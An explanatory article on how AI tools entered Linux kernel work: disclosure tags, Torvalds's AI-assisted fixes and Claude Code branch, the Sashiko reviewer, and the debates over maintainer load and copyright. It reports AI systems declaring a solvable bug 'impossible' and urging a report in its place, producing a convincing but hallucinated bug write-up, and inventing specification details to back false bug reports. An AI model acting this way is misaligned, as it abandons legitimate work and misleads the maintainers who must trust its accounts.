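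Kernel developers use "assisted" more loosely, for any contribution from an AI tool. In a mailing list debate about when a patch needs a label, one participant asked how much help was enough. The participant's examples included a patch that somebody had an LLM "one-shot vibe-code" and a patch that an LLM wrote but a person carefully reviewed. The kernel uses the same label for both, although a reviewer would want to treat them very differently.

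### What a sign-off certifies

Kernel developers end the description of a patch with a line that reads "Signed-off-by:", followed by their name and email address. With it they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the project introduced in 2004, when a company called SCO was claiming that Linux contained its code. The signer certifies one of three things:

- They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source license.
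- It builds on earlier work, and the license of that work allows them to submit it with changes.
- They received it from another person who certified one of these things, and they have not changed it.

The certificate covers the right to submit code, not whether the code works. Sasha Levin (2025), in *[PATCH] docs*, wrote down the kernel's additional rules for AI-generated code in December 2025, after maintainers had agreed on them at that year's summit. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) summarizes them. An AI agent must never add a Signed-off-by line. The person who submits the patch must add their own and review all the AI-generated code. The code must also be compatible with the kernel's license, version 2 of the GPL.

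A tool can't meaningfully sign off on code, because it has no legal rights in the code and nobody can hold it to a promise. The certificate's third option doesn't help, since it requires another person to have already certified the code. Anyone who submits code from Claude Code therefore has to rely on their own part in creating it or on the license of the earlier work. It is legally unsettled how well these grounds fit code that a person only described.

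A patch collects sign-offs as it moves toward mainline. Levin's rules have sign-offs from Levin and from Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer, who accepted the rules. Reviewers add a separate "Reviewed-by" line. Three other developers did so when Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, changed the rules in July, and Corbet again signed off at the end. If the patch later causes trouble, developers can see from these lines whom to ask.

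This system gives less protection when Torvalds is the author. He is as responsible for the code as any other author, but there is no one above him who can reject it.

A sign-off also can't prove that the signer read the code, and the project has no way to measure how seriously people take the human review rule. When the rules were new, It's FOSS wrote in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* that the policy's success would depend on that.

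### The Assisted-by tag

The rules also called for an "Assisted-by" line if an AI tool had helped with a patch. The line originally gave the agent's name and the model version, followed by any specialized analysis tools. In March 2026 the developer Bart Van Assche pointed out that the kernel's own patch-checking script flagged the new tag as a problem.

Brauner's change in July shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the model names were free advertising for proprietary software companies and were of little or no use to reviewers. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who maintains a tool for handling emailed patches, suggested listing what the LLM had done, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A line like that on Torvalds's patches would have shown whether Claude Code also designed them.

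By October the maintainers had agreed to drop the tag requirement, after Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce it or drop it. According to LWN's count, reported by Linux Stans, 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate carried the tag, about 10%, but one maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a patch series.

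Levin posted a patch on October 9 to remove the requirement from the documentation. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that several prominent maintainers supported the change but warned readers not to treat it as merged. Posch was certain it would go ahead. The duty to sign off and take responsibility stays the same either way.

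No published account of Torvalds's branch reports whether the eight patches carry an Assisted-by or Signed-off-by line. On October 10, the date of the top commit, contributors were still supposed to include the Assisted-by tag under the written rules, although the maintainers had agreed two days earlier to drop it. Leaving it out would not have hidden the use of an LLM, since the branch has "with-llm" in its name and the commit message identifies the tool. A missing sign-off would matter more, but only if Torvalds wanted to merge the patches.

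### A convincing write-up

Levin ran into trouble with the tag on December 23, 2025, the day he posted the rules that required it. He also proposed a fix that day for a race in iomap, code that several filesystems use to read and write files through the page cache. He sent it as a request for comments and tagged it as assisted by Claude Opus 4.5. Joanne Koong, another kernel developer, thanked him for the patch and the "detailed writeup".

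Wilcox replied to Koong that the important line was the Assisted-by tag. Levin, he wrote, had produced "a very convincingly worded writeup that's hallucinated".

Levin answered that he had also "spent a few hours trying to figure it out" to unblock testing, "but sure - thanks". He linked to the full log of the failed test and offered to test any patches Wilcox might have.

The log's URL refers to a kernel warning in one of iomap's functions, so Levin had a real failure to explain, but Wilcox objected to the explanation. Explaining a race requires describing a particular order of events on different processor cores, and a language model can easily write a plausible order that the code doesn't allow. Few people can quickly tell such an order from a possible one, and Koong had thanked Levin for the explanation just before Wilcox objected.

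However, Wilcox's message did not identify a wrong step in the explanation, and Levin's did not defend any of the steps, so the exchange doesn't establish that the explanation was false. Wilcox knows this part of the kernel very well, which gives his opinion some weight, but the only evidence he cited was the tag. The hours Levin spent don't prove him right either. Levin's log was more useful, because other developers could look for the cause in it without relying on anything Claude had written.

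Claude Code also wrote the first draft of Torvalds's commit message. Wilcox would be an obvious reviewer for the series. He and other reviewers would have to check that each problem on the list is real and look for problems the tool missed.

### What disclosure can do for a reviewer

Kernel developers had argued over the value of the tag for months before the summit. In July, Jeff Layton proposed dropping it because it gave reviewers so little information and not everyone used it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied that the project should get people to follow the rule, because he wanted to know when somebody was using an LLM. One developer in the debate said that knowing this helped in deciding how to review a patch and how much priority to give it.

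A clear, detailed account of a bug used to be fairly good evidence that the author understood it, because it was hard to write one otherwise. An author can now generate one with an LLM without understanding the bug. A reviewer who knows that an LLM was used can ask the author to explain the fix in their own words, or go straight to the test log.

The absence of a tag is much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that contributors had used an LLM for half of the 18,533 changes. Even if every tag was accurate, about 7,400 of the 16,649 untagged changes (44%) would also involve an LLM.

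Vlastimil Babka, who works on memory management, wrote in July that enforcement was impossible because people can deny having used an LLM even if a patch shows many signs of it. He thought this had probably already happened in memory management, though he acknowledged there was no proof.

Disclosure can also hurt honest contributors. If Levin had left out the tag, Wilcox would have had to find a mistake in the write-up before dismissing it. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds told the summit that he thought many people were ashamed to admit using these tools, and he worried that a mandatory tag might scare them away from the tools. By then Kroah-Hartman had also changed his mind and supported removing the tag.

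The cover letter gives contributors more room to explain themselves, and Ryabitsev argued for putting the information there in 2025, according to LWN. But a vague paragraph is harder to search for than a standard tag, and a contributor can leave it out just as easily as a tag. Cover letters also often stay in the mailing-list archives when the patches enter the repository, so a developer tracing a bug years later might have to find the original email first. LPAR complains that without the tags, nobody will be able to tell easily whether an LLM wrote the code behind a serious defect. Torvalds put his statement in the commit message, so it would stay with the code if he merged that commit unchanged.

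## How Torvalds came to use AI for kernel work

In 2024, two years before he credited Claude Code in a commit message, Torvalds called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality". Rudra cites the remark to show how much Torvalds's stance has changed. That is only partly fair, since someone can think an industry exaggerates and still find its products useful. But Torvalds has changed his mind about the products too. In Prague he said he "used to think it was just not very good".

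The change seems to have come between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In July 2026 Torvalds said AI's usefulness had been less clear a year earlier, according to Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog about AI tools. In a November 2025 interview with Dirk Hohndel in Seoul, Torvalds was already "fairly positive" about vibe coding as a way into computing. He didn't recommend it for production code because he thought the result would probably be horrible to maintain. He also said he had not been a programmer for almost 20 years.

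### A hobby project over Christmas

It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* dates Torvalds's own first use of AI to the Christmas holidays of 2025, a few weeks after Seoul. He used it on a personal project outside the kernel. He had been experimenting with digital guitar effects and wanted a program that would draw audio samples on the screen, so he could see what an effect did to the sound.

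Torvalds wrote in January 2026 that Google Antigravity had produced this visualizer, as Willison reported at the time. Antigravity is a programming environment in which AI agents write and run code, usually with Google's Gemini models. The visualizer is in Python, which Torvalds knows only slightly. He first searched the web for examples and adapted them, then let Antigravity do the whole job.

This was vibe coding in the full sense, and the risk was low. Torvalds would probably notice if the program drew a curve badly, and nobody else depended on the result.

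The effects work grew into a physical guitar pedal. By May 2026 it was well enough known for Hohndel to joke about it on stage. According to LWN's *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*, he suggested that Torvalds deserved credit for the pedal and a program for logging scuba dives as well as for Linux and Git.

### The debugging session of August 2026

The first known case in the kernel itself began with a fault on Torvalds's own computer, which had an Intel Battlemage graphics card. The kernel controls this card through a driver called Xe. GDM, the program that shows the login screen, kept restarting. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug*, the cause was memory corruption, in which one part of the software overwrites data belonging to another. Such bugs are hard to trace because the program that crashes is often not the one with the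 mistake.

Torvalds titled his fix "drm/xe: Don't hand out the flat CCS storage as usable VRAM". VRAM is the graphics card's own memory, 16 GiB on this card. The card can compress data in VRAM, and the hardware keeps records of the compression in a reserved part of that memory called the flat CCS storage. The driver calculates where the usable memory ends and rounds the result to a convenient boundary, but it was rounding up when it should have rounded down.

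To see why that matters, suppose the driver divides memory into blocks of 64 kilobytes and the reserved area begins in the middle of a block. If the driver rounds up, it offers the whole block to programs, including the half that the hardware needs. Sooner or later a program and the hardware write to the same place. If the driver rounds down, it wastes 32 kilobytes and everything works. (The block size is invented.)

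The correction changed one line, replacing `round_up()` with `round_down()`. Finding the fix took 24 debugging patches and 18 boots, according to It's FOSS. Torvalds called it "a debug session from hell" and said the AI had done "much of the grunt-work". The AI added debugging code to the kernel, analyzed the results and wrote the commit message.

Torvalds said his main contribution was refusing to stop. The AI told him several times that the problem was "impossible and unsolvable" and that they should just write a report about it. He suspected the people who had trained it "may not be quite as stubborn as I am". When he pushed, it went back to adding debugging code and analyzing the results. He let it write the commit message as a form of credit.

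Neither his note nor the article makes clear who spotted the wrong rounding or typed the correction. This hardly matters for judging the patch, since a developer who knows the driver can quickly check a one-word change. The debugging patches were temporary, so even if the AI did find and type the correction, it contributed only one word of lasting kernel code.

According to It's FOSS, Torvalds would have found the bug without AI, only more slowly. That may be true, but nobody can rerun the session to check. If he had accepted the AI's answer, the session would have ended with a report instead of a fix. The article's claim that Torvalds no longer writes kernel code also goes too far, since he had posted a page-cache patch as recently as February.

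The tool Torvalds used in August is unknown. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) reports that the fix went into mainline during the Linux 7.3 merge window and that he marked it for the stable kernels, which bring corrections to versions already in use.

### Sparse, after twenty years

In September 2026 Torvalds returned to sparse, a program he wrote in 2003 to find mistakes in kernel code that an ordinary compiler accepts. For example, kernel developers mark addresses that come from a user's program, because the kernel must never use them directly. Sparse reads the source code and warns about code that ignores the mark. It has its own repository, and developers can run it when they build a kernel.

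Torvalds said it had been "exactly two decades" since he really worked on sparse. He thought he had stopped in September 2006, when Josh Triplett took over, followed by Chris Li and Luc Van Oostenryck. Brown (2027), in the *Linux Magazine* column *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes this as an example of Torvalds using LLMs in kernel work "even in relatively heavy-handed ways".

That description suggests that the LLM did more than answer a few questions, but how it and Torvalds divided the work is much less clear than in the Xe case. Which model he used and how much of the code it wrote are unknown. Torvalds brought his knowledge of the original design, which was twenty years out of date in places. He may well have used the LLM to find his way around code that other people had since changed, but this is a guess.

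### Was October the first time?

Tom's Hardware called the October branch Torvalds's "first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel". The French article *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif* also calls it his first kernel patch co-written with AI. Whether it was the first depends on what kind of AI contribution counts.

| Date | Work | Tool | The AI's part | In mainline? |
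|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas 2025 to January 2026 | Audio visualizer | Google Antigravity | Nearly all the code | No, a hobby project |
| August 2026 | Intel Xe fix | Unknown | Debugging code, analysis, commit message | Yes |
| September 2026 | Sparse | Unknown LLM | Unclear | No, a separate program |
| October 2026 | Page-cache branch | Claude Code | Code, test programs, review, draft of the message | No |

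The Tom's Hardware headline is wrong if it refers to AI-assisted patches, because Torvalds said in the Xe fix commit that AI had helped.

The French wording is a little easier to defend. An AI wrote the commit message in August, but there is no evidence that it wrote the fix. If "co-written" refers to the code, the October patches may have been his first such patches for the kernel.

Torvalds himself seems to have made the same distinction. LWN reported from the Maintainers Summit that he had first used an LLM on the kernel the week before, which seems to conflict with his earlier, vivid description of the August session. The two statements are consistent if he meant the first time he had let an LLM write kernel code that he intended to keep. Sparse would not count either, because it is a separate program. LWN didn't specify what he meant, so he may instead have been speaking loosely.

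### What he said in Prague

The day after the summit, Torvalds spoke with Hohndel again, this time at Open Source Summit Europe. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) reprints much of ZDNet's report on the conversation. "I actually really like using AI," Torvalds said. He called it a wonderful tool for people who treat it as a tool, and said it made programming much more enjoyable for him. He also warned that anyone doing "something real and important" with AI needs to be very careful.

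Torvalds said he doesn't do much programming on the kernel, where other people "do the real work" and he collects the results. But he still enjoys programming immensely.

Most of what Torvalds said about vibe coding concerned newcomers. He started programming around 1981, when computers were simple enough to understand and a beginner's program didn't look so bad next to other people's. Beginners today compare their first programs with polished professional software and may feel their own work is worthless. Vibe coding lets them make something that feels relevant, so he called it "a wonderful way to find joy in programming" and AI a "gateway drug". He had said something similar in Seoul eleven months earlier, and his view of vibe coding for beginners had changed much less than his own habits.

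His example was the guitar pedal. He had written its user interface in C for a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip) with a small screen. It worked, but it looked like "something from the '80s". "I do kernels," he said, and "I use AI to do the things that I'm bad at."

Torvalds first tried a plain prompt, like the ones in YouTube videos, and the result was "horrendous". He then pointed the AI to his C version, which did everything the right way but was ugly.

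This story doesn't support his argument about newcomers very well. Torvalds could correct the AI because he already had a working program and knew exactly how the interface should behave. A beginner with the same horrendous first result would have had no working program to show the AI. The pedal is a better example of an experienced programmer using AI just outside his own field. Beginners may still enjoy vibe coding, though, and he was talking about enjoyment.

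### A field he knows well

When Torvalds mentioned "things that I'm bad at", he was talking about how a screen looks. The remark also fits the Python visualizer, but it fits his kernel work, including the page-cache branch, much less well.

In August Torvalds was working on a graphics driver, which is not his specialty, but he has been debugging kernels since 1991. He praised the AI for doing tedious work, which most programmers can do well even if they don't want to. In September he returned to a program he had designed and then neglected.

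The page cache is even harder to describe as one of Torvalds's weak areas. Few people could have briefed a coding tool on this problem better, since he had suggested the core of the October design by 2023 and in 2024 wrote what PCWPlus describes as a sketch of a possible fix.

The remark could hold under either of two narrower readings, though nothing Torvalds is known to have said about the branch supports them. Delayed freeing affects s390 mainframes and several other parts of the kernel that he may know less well, and Claude Code could have helped him there. He may also think he is bad at writing test programs or long explanations.

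He gave Claude Code most of the work, which suggests a different reason. He had known for years roughly what he wanted to try, but neither he nor anyone else had built it. He had probably held off because the experiment seemed like too much work for an uncertain and rather narrow gain, not because he lacked the knowledge, and an AI tool probably reduced the work enough for him to try it. This also fits what happened in August, when he found the AI useful for doing the work but had to overrule its judgment.

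His ability to check the result may matter more than his skill at the task. He could look at the visualizer's curves and the pedal's screen, and in August he could see whether the login screen stayed up. He could measure the page cache's speed just as easily, but a rare race between a reader and a thread that splits a folio doesn't show up on a screen, so checking for one required his own understanding of the code and other people's. He left the work on a separate branch with a list of known problems, which was consistent with the caution he had urged in Prague.

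Beyond this, we can only guess at his reasons. He may have been short of time, since he spends most of it on other people's changes. He may have wanted some experience of his own before the Maintainers Summit discussed LLMs, which would fit with his starting the week before. Or he may have done it for fun, which would fit with what he said in Prague about enjoying programming. It is also not known why he chose Claude Code after using Antigravity for the visualizer. He could have found it better at kernel code, but he could just as well have been using it since August.

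## The dispute over AI-written code in the kernel

Torvalds can choose his own tools, but as the top-level maintainer he also decides what other kernel developers may use. They had been arguing about AI for more than a year when he published the branch. In August 2025, LWN reported that there had "not been a flood of vibe-coded memory-management patches — yet". By October 2026, even harsh critics in the project acknowledged that AI tools find real bugs. Developers argued mostly about who should check the output and whether the kernel should rely on such tools at all.

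### Why Torvalds wants no special rule

In November 2025, the Technical Advisory Board, a group elected by kernel developers, was drafting guidelines for tool-generated contributions. Dave Hansen, in *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, wrote that the draft only restated existing practice: contributors should show their work and make it easy to review. Torvalds took a similar view that month. Brown quotes him as saying that the rule "should not aim to treat AI as anything special at all" and should just be about tooling. He conceded that AI can make the result "much more subtle", but did not think the issue was new.

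He argues that kernel developers have long accepted patches generated by programs, judging them by the result and holding the sender responsible, and that they should treat an LLM as another such program.

Most of the changes in the second release candidate of Linux 7.4 are scripted ones from Coccinelle, a program that applies a hand-written editing rule wherever it fits. Torvalds called them very straightforward, mostly one or two lines each, though they touch thousands of files. A reviewer who understands the rule knows roughly what every edit does. LLM patches don't come with such a rule, so somebody has to read each one. The subtlety that Torvalds conceded therefore matters in practice, even if the principle is old.

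### How much AI added to Linux 7.3

Linux 7.3 set records for commits and developers. *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025) and *Development statistics for 6.17* (2025) give comparable figures from a year earlier.

| Release | Date | Commits | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 |
| 6.17 | September 2025 | 13,089 | 2,038 | 298 |
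| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

Compared with 6.17, Linux 7.3 had 43% more commits, 48% more developers and 2.7 times as many first-time contributors. Commits per developer fell slightly, from 6.4 to 6.2, so if AI caused the growth, it did so mainly by bringing in more people. But people start contributing for many reasons. When the number of newcomers rose in Linux 7.0, LWN called the possible explanations "guesswork".

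Vaughan-Nichols attributes the size of 7.3 to AI-related fixes and an enormous set of AMD graphics headers. The headers and their accompanying code made up about a third of the text of the 7.3-rc1 patch. But a handful of commits can add a huge amount of text, so the headers explain little of the record number of commits.

Only partial figures exist for AI's share of kernel patches. Jakub Kicinski, the networking maintainer, estimated that a third to a half of 648 networking patches "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". His estimate covers only one part of the kernel, and he based it on how the patches looked.

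Counts of Assisted-by tags cover the whole kernel but miss AI-assisted commits that lack the tag. Tagged commits rose from 31 in Linux 7.0 to 1,884 in Linux 7.3, though some of the rise may come from better tagging. Linux 7.3 had 5,676 more commits in total than Linux 6.17. Even if none of the tagged commits would have existed without AI, they would account for only about a third of that increase. Untagged AI-assisted commits could account for much of the rest, but nobody can count them.

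Reporters have sometimes been less careful. According to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, they treated a joke he made in September as an explanation for the release's size. In March, Kicinski (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Networking for v7.0-rc3*, suspected that AI tools were behind a pull request almost twice the usual size, but added that the data "doesn't necessarily bear that out".

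### The load on maintainers

Commit counts leave out bug reports, duplicates and rejected patches, which also take up maintainers' time. Torvalds complained about these several times in 2026. The FPS Review's *Linux 7.0 Is Here* reports that in April he suspected AI tools would "keep finding corner cases for us for a while" and that this might be the "new normal". In May he wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026) reports that he objected the same month to trivial and badly timed fixes in 7.1-rc5, some prompted by AI reviews.

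The networking maintainers dealt with part of the problem by deleting code. AI tools can find bugs in drivers that hardly anyone uses, and somebody still has to answer the reports. The article *Linux 7.1* describes an April pull request from Kicinski that removed 138,000 lines. He wrote that the code had to have a dedicated owner or be removed for the developers to have "a fighting chance of surviving the LLM-pocalypse". In August he wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed, of course." Soon afterwards, Greg Kroah-Hartman warned of a "rough" 7.3 cycle, according to Phoronix's *Greg KH Forewarns Of "Rough" Linux 7.3 Kernel Cycle*.

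According to Rudra, Torvalds said in Prague that AI is improving the code base but that the load on maintainers has become a real problem. Maintainers have to spend time on both correct and false bug reports, but only the correct ones improve the kernel. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* notes his warning that it can take hours to tell a fabricated bug from a real one.

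Torvalds was a little more hopeful in the 7.4-rc2 announcement of November 8. The release followed the largest rc1 ever, and he wrote that AI fixes had driven much of rc2 as well. He planned to stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted". He also passed on a claim by BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. BPF is the part of the kernel that checks that small programs supplied by users are safe and then runs them. Torvalds said the claim "sounds lovely if true", but thought most other areas had not reached that point.

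If BPF developers receive 50 reports a week and fix 60, a backlog of 200 disappears in 20 weeks. (These numbers are invented, since neither man gave any.) But somebody has to write and review 60 fixes a week. Starovoitov's name is on 40 of the commits in rc2, so a shrinking backlog can still mean a lot of work for one person.

The Tom's Hardware headline *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* goes further than Torvalds's message. He wrote "much", not "most", and did not say that AI had written all the BPF fixes. No final commit count for Linux 7.4 exists yet.

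### AI reviewers on the mailing lists

Kernel developers also argue about AI that reviews patches. The best-known tool is Sashiko, which pointed out the race condition in Gladyshev's counter patch. According to its project page, Sashiko monitors the public mailing lists and examines proposed changes in several stages, covering topics including architecture, security and concurrency. It uses a collection of prompts for each part of the kernel, which the developer Chris Mason started. Each mailing list can be set to receive its comments or not, and it can't change or block a patch.

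The project estimates that Sashiko finds 53.6% of bugs in proposed patches, with a false positive rate "within 20%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. The project considers this better than human review, because people had already reviewed the patches and missed these bugs. But the test leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught, so it shows that Sashiko adds to human review, not that it is better.

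In May 2026 the Sashiko bot began sending Reviewed-by lines for patches in which it found no problems. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that such a line states a person's opinion and that a tool can't have opinions. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, found no such rule and said he trusted Sashiko "significantly more than human reviews".

Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the disputed text, said he had been thinking of human reviewers and suggested a "Scanned-by" line instead. Konstantin Ryabitsev pointed out that Reviewed-by makes a person responsible for the change, and that kernel software later emails that person about it. Jani Nikula of Intel explained that changes to parts of the graphics code must involve at least two people, and he expected this to remain. Roman Gushchin of Google, one of Sashiko's creators, paused the lines the same day.

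Kozlowski and Roeck did not settle how accurate the reviews are. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80 to 90% of the reported bugs were false positives, which would mean disproving four to nine reports for every real bug. Roeck estimated that 80 to 90% were real. Neither published a count. Both estimates could be about right, because the two maintain different parts of the kernel.

Mauro Carvalho Chehab, a media and documentation developer, received nine review replies to a series of 13 patches, some of which explained the purpose of his own patches to him. He wanted one short email per series. Sashiko also reported old bugs near the changed lines, which the patch's author had not caused. In April Gushchin was working on a way to put these bugs in a separate database for maintainers.

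The ext4 developers began using the tool more gradually. At first, only the patch's author and the maintainer received the reviews. Once people were satisfied with the false positive rate, they decided to copy the reviews to the whole ext4 list.

### The directive of July 2026

In July, Laurent Pinchart, who develops camera and media drivers, suggested that somebody sort through Sashiko's output before it reached patch authors. He based this on recommendations from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects. Gushchin answered that this would make the tool less useful and called Pinchart's position anti-LLM.

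Torvalds responded to the dispute on July 14 in a message reprinted in Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds*. He wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who disagreed could fork it (start a separate version) or walk away. He said he was not forcing anybody to use AI, but would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it. He acknowledged that the tools can be painful for maintainers, and wanted developers to make sure the tools help.

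Pinchart had asked for much less than a ban. The Software Freedom Conservancy had concluded that outright bans alone were "no longer a good strategic choice". Its recommendations, as quoted in a reply to its announcement (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2026), say that projects "should not shun contributors who choose to use" AI systems. Torvalds made clear that the kernel would not ban AI, but he did not settle who should filter out its mistakes. His wish for tools that help maintainers could even support Pinchart's proposal, provided maintainers don't have to do that filtering.

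### Plausible mistakes and scarce reviewers

The strongest practical objection is that anyone can use AI to generate a patch or bug report in minutes, but only a few experts can check it, and their number doesn't grow with the number of submissions. Those who want limits conclude that senders must check the work first, or maintainers must be free to ignore it.

In *Citation Needed*, Tabba (2026) writes that on difficult code Sashiko sometimes invents a detail of the processor architecture and confidently reports a bug based on it. He cites Marc Zyngier, who maintains virtualization code for Arm processors and finds it particularly annoying when a tool gets "creative about specifications". Such a report is plausible enough that a maintainer has to look up the real specification to disprove it. Tabba considers this worse than a missed bug. Wilcox had a similar complaint about Levin's write-up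 in December.

The usual answer is to let AI do more of the checking. Kicinski's team does this with multi-model reviews, which Meta helps pay for. Kicinski also considered letting LLMs handle routine work and "maybe" apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed. Corbet commented, "What could possibly go wrong?" in a discussion of this started by davidgerard, a critic of AI, on the kernel developers' social network.

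Chehab's reply to the complaints about accuracy is stronger. He wrote that even an AI reviewer only 20 to 30% as accurate as a person is valuable if it reliably catches security holes that attackers could find with their own LLMs. Catching these holes doesn't reduce anyone's workload, but banning the tool would not remove the bugs.

### Copyright

In May 2026, a free software contributor from outside the project sent a message titled *Concerns about AI code in the kernel*. The contributor had little objection to LLMs that point out bugs, but objected to generated code in the kernel. The message argued that the GPL and proper attribution keep free software healthy, and that the kernel should not contain LLM output because LLMs may reproduce other people's work from their training data without credit.

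Ted Ts'o, who maintains ext4, raised nearly the opposite problem in April. He said developers can safely ignore copyright when an LLM reviews code, but the copyright status of text it generates is unclear. He wrote that purely machine-generated output has no copyright in Europe. If so, the kernel's developers could not use the GPL to stop a company from taking a purely generated passage. Ts'o added that human changes could restore copyright, and that the combined work could then fall under the GPL.

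That is a partial answer for code that a developer has reworked thoroughly. It doesn't help with code copied from a program under an incompatible license, because editing a copy doesn't remove the original author's rights. The person who signs off is responsible for such a mistake but may have no way of noticing it.

Ts'o has also argued against sweeping bans. LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026) quotes him pointing out that developers have used neural networks since 2018 to choose bug fixes for long-term kernels. A ban on everything built with AI tools would therefore mean returning to a very old kernel. This is a good objection to a loosely worded ban, but it has less force against a ban on generated code, because those networks only chose fixes that had already been written.

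### Dependence on a proprietary service

Kozlowski and Pinchart also dislike relying on closed models. Free software developers want to inspect and run their own tools, but only the company that owns a proprietary model can do that. The company can also change the price or withdraw the service. They therefore think the project should not make such a model a normal part of development.

Ts'o replied that kernel developers had already accepted reports from Coverity, a commercial code checker, and from Intel's closed test service, because the reports were useful. Pinchart thought Coverity was a fairer comparison than Intel's service, which was a closed program that ran open tools such as compilers. Sashiko is the reverse, an open program that runs a closed model.

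Gushchin answered that Sashiko itself is free software and works with various models, including open ones. He said the public service used Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not have to. Chehab wanted to run it on his own graphics card before sending patches. Gushchin had tried this on a laptop and got perhaps a few hundred tokens (word fragments) per second from a model of reduced quality. An average review uses 3.5 million tokens, which would take more than three hours at 300 per second, so in practice most contributors depend on somebody else's computers.

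Kernel developers have depended on a proprietary tool before. They used BitKeeper to manage their code until 2005, when its owner withdrew the free version and Torvalds wrote Git to replace it. Replacing a frontier language model would be much harder.

### Learning to write kernel code

In August, Kroah-Hartman began rejecting LLM-generated patches for `drivers/staging`, a part of the kernel kept mainly for newcomers to practice simple cleanups. A cleanup done by an LLM defeats that purpose because nobody learns from it. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* compares the area to a gym where people have to lift the weights themselves. The rule applies only to `drivers/staging`, and Kroah-Hartman has himself used AI to find kernel bugs.

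Greg Kroah-Hartman makes an exception for security fixes that the sender has tested on the actual hardware. A reader commenting on his social media announcement (gregkh, 2026) quotes his reason for caution, which is that at least a third of what even the best tools report as security problems is "flat out wrong or harmful".

Pinchart applied the same reasoning to reviewers. An inexperienced person's review may be of little use today, but the person improves, and the kernel needs more skilled reviewers. He argued that a bot doesn't learn from the answers it gets. Newer models may review better, but they don't replace the people who will have to take over from today's maintainers. The best counterargument is Torvalds's view that AI draws beginners into programming, though a beginner who enjoys writing a first program is still far from being able to review a race condition in the page cache.

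### The ethical objection

In *AI in Linux* (2026), free software developer Drew DeVault disputes Torvalds's claim that the project decides on technical merit. He argues that choosing the GPL was itself a political act. He also says Linux is too large for anybody to fork in practice, so critics have to petition the project. The drawbacks they want it to consider include energy use, expensive hardware and the influence Linux lends to AI companies.

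Torvalds's strongest reply is that nobody has to use AI. DeVault answers that this was easier to say when AI only wrote patches, because contributors who disliked it could write their own. Now they increasingly have to respond to Sashiko's comments. Pinchart is also "strongly against forcing patch authors to act on automated LLM review". Chehab disagrees, because a reported security hole is dangerous whatever tool found it. A maintainer could reasonably insist that an author fix a confirmed bug without making them respond to every unconfirmed comment.

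### What the October branch adds

Torvalds's branch differs from a stranger's unchecked submission. He knows this code well, and he did not ask anyone to merge the patches, so only reviewers who chose to look at them spent time on them. Other developers also know how to reach him if something breaks, whereas a stranger may be unable to answer the first question about a patch, or may never reply.

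These differences weaken the arguments about time and learning, at least in Torvalds's case. By Kroah-Hartman's reasoning, someone who has done the work himself for 35 years may well use an AI tool. The differences do little to answer the other objections. Claude Code is just as proprietary when an expert uses it, and its output raises the same copyright questions. DeVault had warned in July that AI companies would profit from the project's reputation, and three months later, headlines in several countries mentioned Torvalds and Claude Code together.

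The kernel's written guidance doesn't exempt experts. According to The Next Web's summary, maintainers may ask for more testing of tool-assisted work, give it lower priority or reject it without detailed review, and contributors should expect more scrutiny the more the tool produced. By that standard, eight patches written by Claude Code would deserve a great deal of scrutiny, even with Torvalds directing the work.

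Reactions to the branch reflected existing views on AI in the kernel. Tom's Hardware reported on October 16 that supporters and opponents were still bickering. Outside the project, some of the technology press was enthusiastic, while the LPAR blog attacked the kernel's general acceptance of AI.

Supporters can cite the branch as an example of an expert trying an old idea that nobody had found time for. It is much weaker evidence about the 807 people who contributed to Linux for the first time in 7.3. Maintainers have to judge their patches without knowing whether the sender could have written the code or can explain it.
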